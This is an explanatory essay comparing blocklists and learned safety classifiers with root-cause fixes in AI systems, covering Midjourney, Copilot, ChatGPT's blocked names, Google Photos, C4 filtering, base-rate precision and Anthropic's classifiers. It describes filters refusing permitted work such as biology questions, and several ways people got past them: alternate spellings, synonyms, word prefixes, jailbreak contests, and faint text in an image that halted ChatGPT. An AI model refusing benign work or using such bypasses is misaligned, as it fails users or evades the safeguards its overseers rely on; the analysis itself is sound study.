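A filter can raise the average score if r is higher than s on the tasks where it fires. This happens when a wrong answer scores lower than no answer.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c, and declining scores 0. If a model answers with probability p of being right, its average score is p − c(1 − p). This is below zero when p is less than c/(1 + c), so the model should decline below that threshold. The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If wrong advice about combining two medicines is nine times as bad as right advice is good, the threshold rises to 90%.

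The AA-Omniscience Index, run by Artificial Analysis, uses this kind of scoring. *Behold Mythos!* explains that the index balances the facts a model recalls against those it invents. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but also tried to answer 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right, up from 63.6%. If each wrong answer loses one point, both models end up with about 43 points per 100 questions, because the newer model's additional wrong answers cancel its gain in correct ones. Artificial Analysis also found their index scores level.

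The exception applies to a filter only if it fires where the model is likely to be wrong. A blocklist containing "ibuprofen" fires no matter how reliable the answer would have been.

### The argument that patches cost more

People who expect patches to degrade capability and repairs to preserve it seldom set out the whole argument. It seems to need five premises:

1. A blocking patch can only withhold answers. It can't improve any of them.
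2. No filter separates harmful requests from benign ones perfectly, so it will withhold some useful answers.
3. The cause of the behaviour remains, and harms outputs that the patch doesn't cover.
4. That cause often makes the model worse at useful work as well.
5. Repairing the cause disturbs little else.

A blocking patch withholds outputs and can't perfectly separate undesired ones from useful ones, so it reduces capability to some extent. If the underlying cause also harms other outputs and useful work, repairing it brings improvements that the patch doesn't. But the repair leaves the model more capable than the patch would only if these advantages outweigh any capability the repair loses elsewhere.

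A patch can make people better off by allowing the release of a model that would otherwise be withheld. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In the earlier example, a filter that refuses 2% of benign tasks lowers the average score from 0.80 to 0.784. If the only alternative is an older model that scores 0.70, users still gain 0.084. That gain is a good reason to patch, but the filter's capability cost is still 0.016, because it is measured against the same model without the filter.

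A filter that separates harmful from harmless requests imperfectly may still make too few mistakes to matter, although harmful requests are so rare that even a small error rate can mean most blocked requests are harmless. In Vals AI's July 2026 test of Claude Opus 5, counting fallbacks as failures lowered the score on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge, from 91.59% to 91.58%. Anthropic's later revision of the Fable 5 filter reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Some of the remaining false positives are deliberate, because the company blocks a margin of requests that are very likely benign. It also gives some verified life scientists more permissive safeguards, so it can take into account who is asking as well as the text.

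A more basic objection is that root-cause fixes face the same ambiguity. If a toxicologist and a poisoner send identical questions, a model trained to refuse the poisoner will refuse the toxicologist too. The premise is true, but it gives root-cause fixes no advantage in such cases.

For many malfunctions, a cause that a patch leaves in place can plausibly keep producing other unwanted outputs. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that bias acquired in pretraining persists through fine-tuning, so correcting one kind of output may leave others biased. With misuse, the cause is often an ability that the developer wants to keep. In its launch announcement for Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model helped its protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and warns that related abilities could help someone design a dangerous virus. The filter is meant to leave that ability in place.

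The pharmacy's outdated leaflets fit the argument well, because correcting them would improve all the chatbot's answers, while a filter for captopril and ibuprofen would leave it wrong about every other drug in them. But the cause of an undesired behaviour can also help a model do useful work. InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, and when Ouyang and colleagues told it to produce toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Removing its ability to follow instructions would have prevented this but made the model nearly useless. In other cases, a model learns both the harmful behaviour and a valuable skill from the same training data.

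**Little disturbance** is probably the weakest premise, because all of a model's tasks share the same weights. InstructGPT became worse at translation although nobody was trying to change how it translated. The models that replied to dangerous questions with a single letter had simply been trained on multiple-choice science questions. Safety training can also reduce a model's ability to reason, an effect known as the safety tax. However, OpenAI recovered most of InstructGPT's losses, so a careful developer may be able to keep the damage small.

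Whether a repair has a lower capability cost than a patch depends on the patch. If a filter with a good fallback lowers the average score by 0.002, a repair that lowers it by 0.003 does more damage. To do better than that filter, a repair would have to disturb the model very little or bring some improvement of its own. If the filter instead refuses outright and lowers the score by 0.016, the same 0.003 repair would do much less damage than the filter.

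### The selection problem

Finding that patches reduced capability more than root-cause fixes across all published cases wouldn't show that patching caused the difference, because developers may use the two for different problems.

Anthropic's approach to Fable 5 suggests how this could happen. The company uses filters against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It assesses the model's own misbehaviour, such as deception, in the weights that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, and expects the two models to behave similarly in that respect. It can't simply train the hacking ability out of those weights, because Mythos 5 customers want it for defence, whereas nobody wants the deception. Misuse is therefore more likely to get a filter, and any kind of fix for misuse is also likely to interfere with legitimate use.

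A made-up example shows how misleading the averages could be. Developers face 100 misuse problems and 100 malfunctions. Fixing a misuse problem always lowers capability by two points, and fixing a malfunction always raises it by one, whether the developer patches or repairs it. Developers patch 90 of the misuse problems and 10 of the malfunctions, and repair the rest. Patches then reduce capability by 1.7 points on average, while repairs increase it by 0.7. The averages differ by 2.4 points, even though a patch and a repair would have the same effect on capability for any given problem.

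Other differences could distort the comparison in the same way. Developers use patches when they are in a hurry, so some of the capability loss may come from haste. They also patch faults that nobody knows how to repair, and fixing these by any method may reduce capability a lot. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as with biological weapons, they deliberately set filters to block too much. A repair meant to give the same margin of safety might also remove much of the model's ability to help with legitimate biology.

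The division isn't complete, so better comparisons are possible. OpenAI used a prompt to reduce GPT-4o's flattery, a malfunction, before it restored the old model, and many developers both filter harmful requests and train their models to refuse them. The most informative experiment would apply a patch to one copy of a model and a repair to another, then adjust both until the same undesired behaviour was equally rare. Any remaining difference in performance on benign tasks could then reasonably be attributed to the type of fix.

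## Keyword blocklists and the legitimate content they block

A blocklist is the simplest symptom patch, since it needs only some forbidden words and a program to search for them.

### How string matching works

The program first standardizes the text, usually by converting it to lower case and splitting it at spaces and punctuation. It then compares each word, or each short run of words, with the entries on the list, regardless of what the sentence means. If any match exactly, it blocks the request or withholds the answer. Otherwise it lets the text through.

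Some programs search for each listed term anywhere in the text, without first splitting it into words. This lets "overdose" match "overdosed", but it also makes "sex" match "Sussex" and "Middlesex".

Suppose our pharmacy worries that its chatbot might help a poisoner, and puts "overdose" on a blocklist.

| Request | Contains "overdose"? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I took my captopril twice this morning. Is that an overdose?" | Yes | Blocked, although the patient needs an answer |
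| "Summarise this article about falling overdose deaths." | Yes | Blocked, although it is harmless |
| "How do I give my uncle an overdose without him noticing?" | Yes | Blocked, as intended |
| "How many of these pills would my uncle never wake up from?" | No | Passed to the model |

The list gets one of the four right, or two if we count the news article as unimportant. Editing it doesn't help much. Removing "overdose" lets through both the patient and the poisoner, while adding "pills" blocks the last request but also most of the pharmacy's customers. The developer can't make "overdose" count only when the rest of the sentence suggests harmful intent, because each entry applies regardless of context.

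### Image generators

In early 2023 the image generator Midjourney refused prompts containing "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "cervix" and other words for the reproductive system, to stop people making pornography. Julia Rockwell, a data analyst, ran into the ban when she wanted a picture of a placenta for a friend who studies them. Midjourney meant the ban to be temporary, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023). The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) reports that Midjourney accepted "liver", "kidney" and "stethoscope" but not "speculum", and that both Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 would not generate images of abortion pills.

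Rockwell also got around the block by using a British spelling. Midjourney rejected "gynecological exam" but accepted "gynaecological", and returned images of nudity and injuries unrelated to medicine. The model had apparently learned to associate women's bodies with pornography and violence, and the blocklist hid this only when users typed the American spelling. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that companies could remove or rebalance sexualised training images, but that they "lock down the prompts" because it is quicker and cheaper. He said the result is "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

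Most Midjourney users probably lost a few queries, but a medical illustrator would have lost much of the product. A paying Adobe customer had the same problem in July 2024 and complained in a forum thread, *Censorship* (ELRavenous, 2024), that the company's software refused the word "spleen". In the replies, another user suspected that the software had too few pictures of spleens to learn from, but an Adobe community manager tried a similar prompt and got an error tied to the word itself.

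After fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest spread in March 2023, Midjourney added "arrest" to its blocklist, but people could get the same pictures with "handcuffed". The Decoder's *Midjourney ends free image creation but finally comes to the web* points out that the company couldn't keep adding words without making its product less useful. Midjourney soon replaced the list with a model that judges words in context. If this model blocks a prompt, the user can object, and a stronger model then reviews it. That second step is "quite expensive", so Midjourney allowed only 25 unsuccessful objections a day, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*. The company hoped that innocent prompts would have an "almost 100% chance" of getting through.

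The new moderator didn't end the political bans. In July 2023, Boucher (2023) got a "banned prompt" warning after asking for a picture of Joe Biden in a hospital gown. *Midjourney quiets down politics* (Nover) reports that Midjourney later blocked pictures of Biden and Trump before the 2024 election. David Holz, who runs the company, had explained an earlier ban on pictures of China's president, Xi Jinping, by saying "we just want to minimize drama". Unlike the ban on "placenta", these bans covered a subject Midjourney had decided to forbid, so a perfect classifier would have blocked the same pictures.

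### GitHub Copilot's 1,170 words

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it contained a list of 1,170 words, stored as hashes (codes computed from the words) so that nobody could simply read them. Copilot checked both what the programmer had written and its own suggestions against the list. Besides offensive terms, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt, quoted in NYU's *Banned*, thought some entries were there to save GitHub embarrassment rather than to protect users.

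A word like "gender" is seldom offensive in a program, where it usually names a column in a table. But developers in the GitHub discussion *Copilot stops working on gender* reported that Copilot stopped making suggestions in code containing "gender" or "sex". One, who worked in fashion, said categories such as age and gender were integral to the field's data. Another suggested putting "x_" in front of the word. A programmer posting as zibowangkangyu asked for functions that each return the percentage of people in some group. Copilot wrote the one for university education correctly but stalled on those for immigrants and transgender people. The programmer acknowledged that such functions may be rarer in its training data, so this is weaker evidence than the blocklist itself.

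One forbidden column name could stop Copilot's suggestions across most of an affected developer's files. Copilot gave no reason for stopping, so people wasted time looking for a bug. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions now describes content filters and doesn't mention a word list, so GitHub may have dropped the list.

### The names ChatGPT couldn't say

In late November 2024 people noticed that ChatGPT could not say "David Mayer". It would start to answer, delete what it had written and display "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). Users soon found five more blocked names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that none of the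 names caused problems for developers who used OpenAI's models through its API. The block was therefore in the ChatGPT application and not in the model's weights.

The names were probably blocked because ChatGPT had made up claims about the people. It had said that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act, and in April 2023 the company agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also accused Turley, a law professor, of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that never existed.

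This explanation doesn't fit every case. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, was on the list without having asked for a block, and Mark Walters was not on it even though he sued OpenAI for defamation. OpenAI said only that it sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy, and that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* calls the theories about the other names, including Ars Technica's, speculation.

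Most users lost very little. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list, and nobody could have asked it about Zittrain's work on internet law. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), which Zittrain co-founded, posted a screenshot of ChatGPT failing to name the center's director. Turley told The New York Times (*Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?*, 2024) that he had been falsely accused and then "effectively erased".

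The filter also let strangers make ChatGPT stop responding. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, wrote "David Mayer" in faint type on a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website owner could presumably have prevented ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a forbidden name to it.

Blocking six names did not protect anyone else whom ChatGPT might falsely accuse of a crime. A model that stopped inventing biographies would have been better for Hood, Turley and anyone who uses ChatGPT to look people up. But OpenAI probably could not have trained such a model in 28 days, and a name filter was almost guaranteed to work.

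At least one real David Mayer had already had this problem. According to the New York Times, the travel plans and bank transfers of a theatre professor in Manchester kept failing because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the same name.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In the cases so far people lost words or names. Google Photos lost the ability to find a whole group of animals.

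Google Photos labels each picture so that users can search for "cat" and see cats. In 2015 it labelled Black people as gorillas. Google blamed a shortage of Black people in its training images and deleted the label "gorilla" as a temporary measure. Yonatan Zunger, then a senior engineer at Google, promised longer-term work that included "better recognition of dark-skinned faces", according to Business 2 Community.

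Eight years later, The New York Times searched a collection of 44 images. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Apple's photo app failed in nearly the same way, but it did return a result for "gorilla" when the word appeared in the picture, on a roll of Gorilla Tape, according to the newspaper's article in the AI Incident Database.

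It is less clear whether the block is still in place. Biderman and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it is, but they cite the 2023 test. Since that test, Google has put Gemini, its large language model, behind the search box. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports that Google promised to let users switch back to the older search. A search for gorillas might now go through either system, and the 2023 test seems to be the latest published.

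A newer block in the same app looks like a word list. In August 2026 a user complained that Google Photos would not search their own pictures for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", although "hemp" brought up the cannabis pictures and "beer" worked normally. The block would presumably also affect a gardener searching for "weed" or a carpenter searching for "joints". Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) suggests that Gemini's safety filters may be responsible, and learned filters can react to single words. But the user said the older search failed too, which Gemini's filters would not explain. These details come from one user's report, and Google had not replied when the article appeared.

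Few people search for gorillas, so the average loss from Google's 2015 block is tiny, although a zookeeper who searches for them finds nothing. Google may have been right to accept that loss. If one racist label does 1,000 times as much harm as a correct gorilla label does good, the app should apply the label only when it is at least 99.9% likely to be correct. That justifies the block for as long as the model is unreliable, but it doesn't explain why the model was still missing chimpanzees eight years after Google called the fix temporary.

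### Word lists applied to training data

Developers have also used blocklists to filter training data. The best-studied case is C4, a collection of English web pages that Google researchers used to train the T5 model. They started from an April 2019 copy of much of the web and, among other steps, removed every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine.

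In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the word list and compared the two versions. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents (about 8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (about 21%). The removed documents were therefore more than three times as long on average as the remaining ones, at roughly 1,400 tokens against 430.

A blocklist that deletes any page containing a listed word is more likely to delete longer pages, such as a long medical article that mentions sex somewhere. If each word has a small probability q of being on the list, a page of n words survives with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1 in 10,000, the list deletes about 4% of 400-word pages and 39% of 5,000-word pages, even if the longer pages are no more offensive.

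Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary to see what the blocklist had removed. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The researchers also read samples of deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual.

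They then estimated the dialect of each page with a statistical model. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect model was trained on tweets, so its estimates for web pages are rough, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be an artefact. Part of the gap comes from words that are insults in one community and ordinary speech in another.

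Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter web data. They expected models trained on C4 to do worse on text by and about minorities. This is plausible, but they measured what text was missing and did not compare models trained with and without it. They also noted that hateful writing often contains no listed word, so the blocklist missed some of what it was meant to remove.

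Later developers mostly tried other methods. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) catalogues these from 55 technical reports. Some developers kept only pages that resembled Wikipedia or other approved text. Others trained classifiers to recognise toxic writing, as the Dolma team did for its open dataset. The dataset behind the Falcon models excluded websites whose addresses were on a blocklist. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a similar list of about 3.7 million adult addresses, which schools normally use to control internet access. Filtering by address keeps a hospital's page on cervical cancer, but it can remove a whole social network because of some of its users. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for harmful content in some recent reports, such as the one for DeepSeek-V3.

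Stranisci and Hardmeier also tried seven filters on web pages from 2024, counting how many mentions of real people each one removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A second list, of hate terms, removed under 1%, and one of its most frequent matches was "married to". The three toxicity classifiers also removed under 1%, but they removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions of men. The Wikipedia-style filter, which selects for good prose, discarded 15% of sentences but kept about nine tenths of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful, so it is a poor substitute for a harm filter.

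Deleting training documents that contain listed words is a root-cause fix only if the words themselves are the problem. OpenAI's filter for goblins and other creatures fitted its purpose because the company wanted fewer mentions of goblins. C4's word list was meant to reduce hateful and pornographic text, but it selected pages by vocabulary, which is a symptom of such text and also appears in sex education. The list missed much of the cause, even though it was applied at the earliest stage of development.

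### When a blocklist is good enough

Blocklists have several advantages. A developer can add an entry in minutes, which matters when fake arrest photographs are spreading. Matching takes almost no computing power, whereas Midjourney had to ration its contextual reviews. The same text always gets the same result, so a tester can check exactly what an entry blocks. Anyone can inspect a published list, which made the audit of C4 possible. GitHub gave up this last advantage when it hashed Copilot's list.

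Most false positives come from short, common words, and long, unusual strings cause hardly any. For example, Copilot can block suggestions that match publicly available code, and a programmer won't trigger that filter just by mentioning gender.

A leaked password or access key is the ideal blocklist entry. Suppose a company finds that its chatbot sometimes repeats a key made of 40 random hexadecimal digits. There are 16⁴⁰ such keys, or about 10⁴⁸, so an innocent answer will practically never contain this one, and blocking it doesn't measurably reduce the chatbot's capability. The filter can still miss the key if a user persuades the model to put spaces between the digits, so the company should also cancel the key and issue a new one.

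## Why filters for rare harms mostly stop harmless requests

A blocklist stops harmless text because it ignores context. Even if a filter judges context well, most of the requests it blocks can be harmless, because very few requests are harmful.

### Precision and the base rate

The base rate, π, is the share of all requests that are in fact harmful. The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign requests that it flags by mistake. Correct flags therefore make up TPR·π of all traffic, and mistaken ones make up FPR·(1 − π). Precision is the share of flags that are correct:

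precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

Suppose a chat service gets 10 million requests a day, 1 in 100,000 of them is harmful, and its filter detects 95% of the harmful ones. Those numbers are assumptions, but we can take two figures for the false positive rate from Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version flagged 0.38% of live queries and a later one flagged 0.05%.

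The service gets 100 harmful requests a day, and the filter flags 95 of them. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 benign requests, so precision is 95/5,095, or about 1.9%. At a rate of 0.38%, it flags about 38,000 benign requests, and precision falls to about 0.25%.

Catching more of the harmful requests hardly raises precision. A filter that caught all 100 would still have a precision of only 2.0%, while halving the lower false positive rate would raise precision to 3.7%. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, the same as the base rate.

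### How common harmful requests are

Published base rates vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can foresee unethical actions, puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real use, based on public collections of chats and covering many kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These messages aren't misuse, but because they are so rare, most of what a detector flags can likewise be false alarms.

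The closest thing to a base rate for requests for help with biological weapons comes from a mistake at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not cover about 50,000 contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to test it. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use.

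Even if all 62 had been harmful, the rate would be about one in 2 million exchanges. Contractors aren't the general public, and Sonnet 5 may have missed some cases. Still, the assumed rate of 1 in 100,000 looks more likely to be too high than too low for biological weapons.

Real attempts do seem to occur. McPhillips reports five case studies that Anthropic published in September 2026 (*Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million accounts banned in the second half of 2025 for violations of all kinds. Neither figure comes with a total number of requests or accounts, so neither gives a rate.

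The table shows the precision of a filter with 95% detection at each of these base rates.

| Base rate | What it describes | Precision at 0.05% FPR | Precision at 0.38% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A test set that is half harmful | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 8% | Malicious queries of many kinds | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| 0.05% | Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 49% | 11% |
| 0.01% | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 16% | 2.4% |
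| 1 in 100,000 | The assumption in the example | 1.9% | 0.25% |
| 1 in 2 million | All 62 unexplained contractor transcripts | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Almost all the requests that a weapons filter flags are therefore harmless, even if the filter is as accurate as a general abuse filter that is right nearly every time it flags a request.

### Test sets and live traffic

Researchers often test filters on sets in which about half the examples are harmful, because they need enough of both kinds to measure errors. Precision, the share of flagged requests that are actually harmful, is far higher on such a set than in use. *PreAct-Bench* gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of malicious queries and passes 90% of benign ones. On a balanced test its precision would be 90%. At a base rate of 8% it is 44%, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be 0.009%, or about one correct flag in 11,000.

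The difference can change which filter a developer should choose. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble, which combines several detectors of AI-generated images, with a single detector. The ensemble looked better on the test set, but its false positive rate was 9.4 times as high. If only 1% of images were synthetic, its precision would therefore be 13%, against 57% for the single detector. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for spotting invented citations, notes that the ratio of detection rate to false positive rate determines which tool is more precise at any base rate. The base rate then determines how precise that tool is. With 2% of citations invented, the best tools found one invented citation for every six to ten flags.

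Overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well a filter works at a low false positive rate. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting models reason before they judged a text improved their overall accuracy. But at a false positive rate of 1%, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. Given these results, 95% detection at a false positive rate of 0.05% is a generous assumption.

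A developer also can't treat the classifier's confidence score as the probability that a request is harmful. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open models that screen requests or answers and found that they tended to be overconfident (*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*). Even a well-calibrated score would need correcting if it came from a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests. On such a test, a score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that a request is harmful. If only 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, the same evidence gives a probability of about 1 in 5,300.

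Some tests can't measure false positives. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests models and filters on 1,100 medical queries that all call for refusal, caution or redirection, so a filter that flagged every query, harmless or not, would do very well at detecting them.

Live traffic has the right mix of requests, but the share that a filter refuses is TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π), which includes correct refusals and so differs from the false positive rate. In our example the difference is small. If the filter refused exactly 0.05% of requests, 95 of the 5,000 refusals would be correct, and the false positive rate would be 0.049%. But if 0.05% of requests were harmful, nearly all the refusals could be correct. A live refusal rate is therefore only an upper limit on wrongful refusals, and somebody has to read a sample of the refusals to estimate how many are wrongful.

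### Long sessions and unlucky specialists

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the chance of an interruption grows with the number of requests, and people rarely send just one. If the filter wrongly flags each exchange with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one interruption in n exchanges is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At 0.05%, that is about 1% for a conversation of 20 exchanges and 9.5% for an agent that takes 200 steps to finish a task. At 0.38%, the chances are 7.3% and 53%.

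In practice the errors are not independent, because exchanges in a session tend to share a subject and much of their text. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* warns that biology content, complicated system prompts and git commit hashes (strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program) can trigger the filters. An agent working through a project's history may encounter these hashes at every step, while someone planning a holiday will probably never trigger the filters.

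When false flags cluster in certain sessions, fewer sessions are interrupted, but those few are interrupted repeatedly. If 1 session in 200 is about biology, and the filter wrongly flags 10% of exchanges in those sessions and none elsewhere, the average rate of false flags is still 0.05%. Only 0.44% of all 20-exchange sessions are then interrupted, less than half the earlier figure, but 88% of the biology sessions are. Almost no 200-step biology task would finish without an interruption.

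In June 2026, the pseudonymous tester seconds0 put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard set of exams to Claude Fable 5, and the filter blocked 43 of them. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to give precise rates, but the gap between subjects is too large to be luck.

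Biologists therefore could not use Anthropic's estimate of fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions to predict how often they would encounter it. Even after narrowing the filter in August, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

### Checking flagged requests again

A developer can raise precision by running a second check on the requests that the first one flags. In the example, the first check flags 95 harmful and 5,000 benign requests. If a second check confirms 95% of the harmful ones and clears 90% of the benign ones, about 90 harmful and 500 benign requests remain flagged, and precision rises from 1.9% to 15%. The system also misses about five more harmful requests a day. A slow, expensive second check is practical because it handles 5,095 requests instead of 10 million.

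Using two stages also allows the first check to be much less careful. In the newer Anthropic system, the first stage passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second. For our service, that would be 550,000 requests a day. The second stage could wrongly confirm 0.9% of them and still block only about 5,000 benign requests, which is a far easier target than a false positive rate of 0.05% on all requests.

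These calculations depend on how the second check treats the harmless requests that the first wrongly flagged. If both checks react to the word "pathogen", the second will repeat most of the first one's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their two stages were less closely correlated than those of two conventional classifiers. But they measured this on attempted attacks, so it is better evidence that the stages miss different attacks than that they wrongly flag different requests from biologists.

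Information about the user can be more useful than another reading of the text. In the contractor review, knowing which transcripts came from staff and red-teamers eliminated 95% of the flags. Many of those transcripts may well have contained dangerous questions, but asking them was part of the users' job.

### When a mostly wrong filter is worth having

Low precision doesn't by itself make a filter a bad idea. Let M be the cost of letting a harmful request through and B the cost of wrongly blocking a benign one. The filter does more good than harm if

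precision × M > (1 − precision) × B

or, equivalently, if M/B is greater than (1 − precision)/precision. At 1.9% precision the filter blocks 5,000 benign requests for every 95 harmful ones, so it is worth having if a missed harm costs more than about 53 times as much as a wrongful block. At 0.25% the threshold is 400 times, and with the second check it drops to about 5.5.

A filter against biological weapons could easily pass this test, while one against mild rudeness would fail it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 implies expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. At the low end, $100 billion, the event itself would cost about $10 trillion. If a wrongful block costs the user $10 of lost time, 53 wrongful blocks cost $530. The filter would be justified if a harmful request that would otherwise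 get through had even about one chance in 19 billion of causing the event.

This argument is somewhat too permissive, since it can justify almost any filter if the catastrophe is large enough. It also assumes that blocking the request prevents the harm. An attacker may rephrase the question, use another company's model or fail for reasons unrelated to the filter. If a block prevents only 1 in 100 of the harms that would otherwise follow, M has to be 5,300 times B instead of 53 times. $10 is probably much too low for a drug company that can't use the model for its main work.

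The rule also compares the whole filter with no filter, which is the wrong comparison for deciding how strict to make it. Suppose lowering the score needed for a block raises detection from 95% to 97% and the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.38%. The stricter filter is better than no filter if a missed harm is at least about 390 times as bad as a wrongful block. But the change stops only two more harmful requests a day and blocks 33,000 more benign ones, so the extra strictness is justified only if a missed harm is at least 16,500 times as bad.

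## Learned safety classifiers and how far their costs have fallen

A filter against a rare harm checks every request, so almost all of its computing and most of its mistakes involve harmless requests. In early 2025, the computing and the mistakes limited where Anthropic could use its strongest filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Within a year the company had greatly reduced both. It then launched Claude Fable 5 with filters so broad that the model was nearly useless for biology, and spent the summer narrowing them.

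### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the filter should allow and block. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Claude then writes many requests and answers to illustrate the rules. Anthropic translates these into other languages and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. It uses the examples to train one classifier for requests and another for answers, and adds benign requests from a contractor to discourage false positives. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

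In a two-month contest, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to get past an early prototype with a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make the model answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

A revised version had much smaller side effects. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. Anthropic then let the public attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The revised version may have been weaker than the prototype, but the two contests aren't directly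 comparable, because the public one attracted more people and had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer counted.

Anthropic measured the 0.38-point rise on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 of them. The rise was not statistically significant, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose the model refused 1% of conversations (50) without the classifiers and 1.38% (69) with them. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is 5,000, the standard error of the difference is

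√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] ≈ 0.22 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.81 points, so it includes zero. This assumes a starting rate of 1%, and a higher rate would widen the interval.

The classifiers still almost certainly caused some rise in refusals, because a filter can add refusals but can't remove any. The sample was also too small to rule out a rise twice as large as the estimate.

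### A cheap probe in front of an expensive classifier

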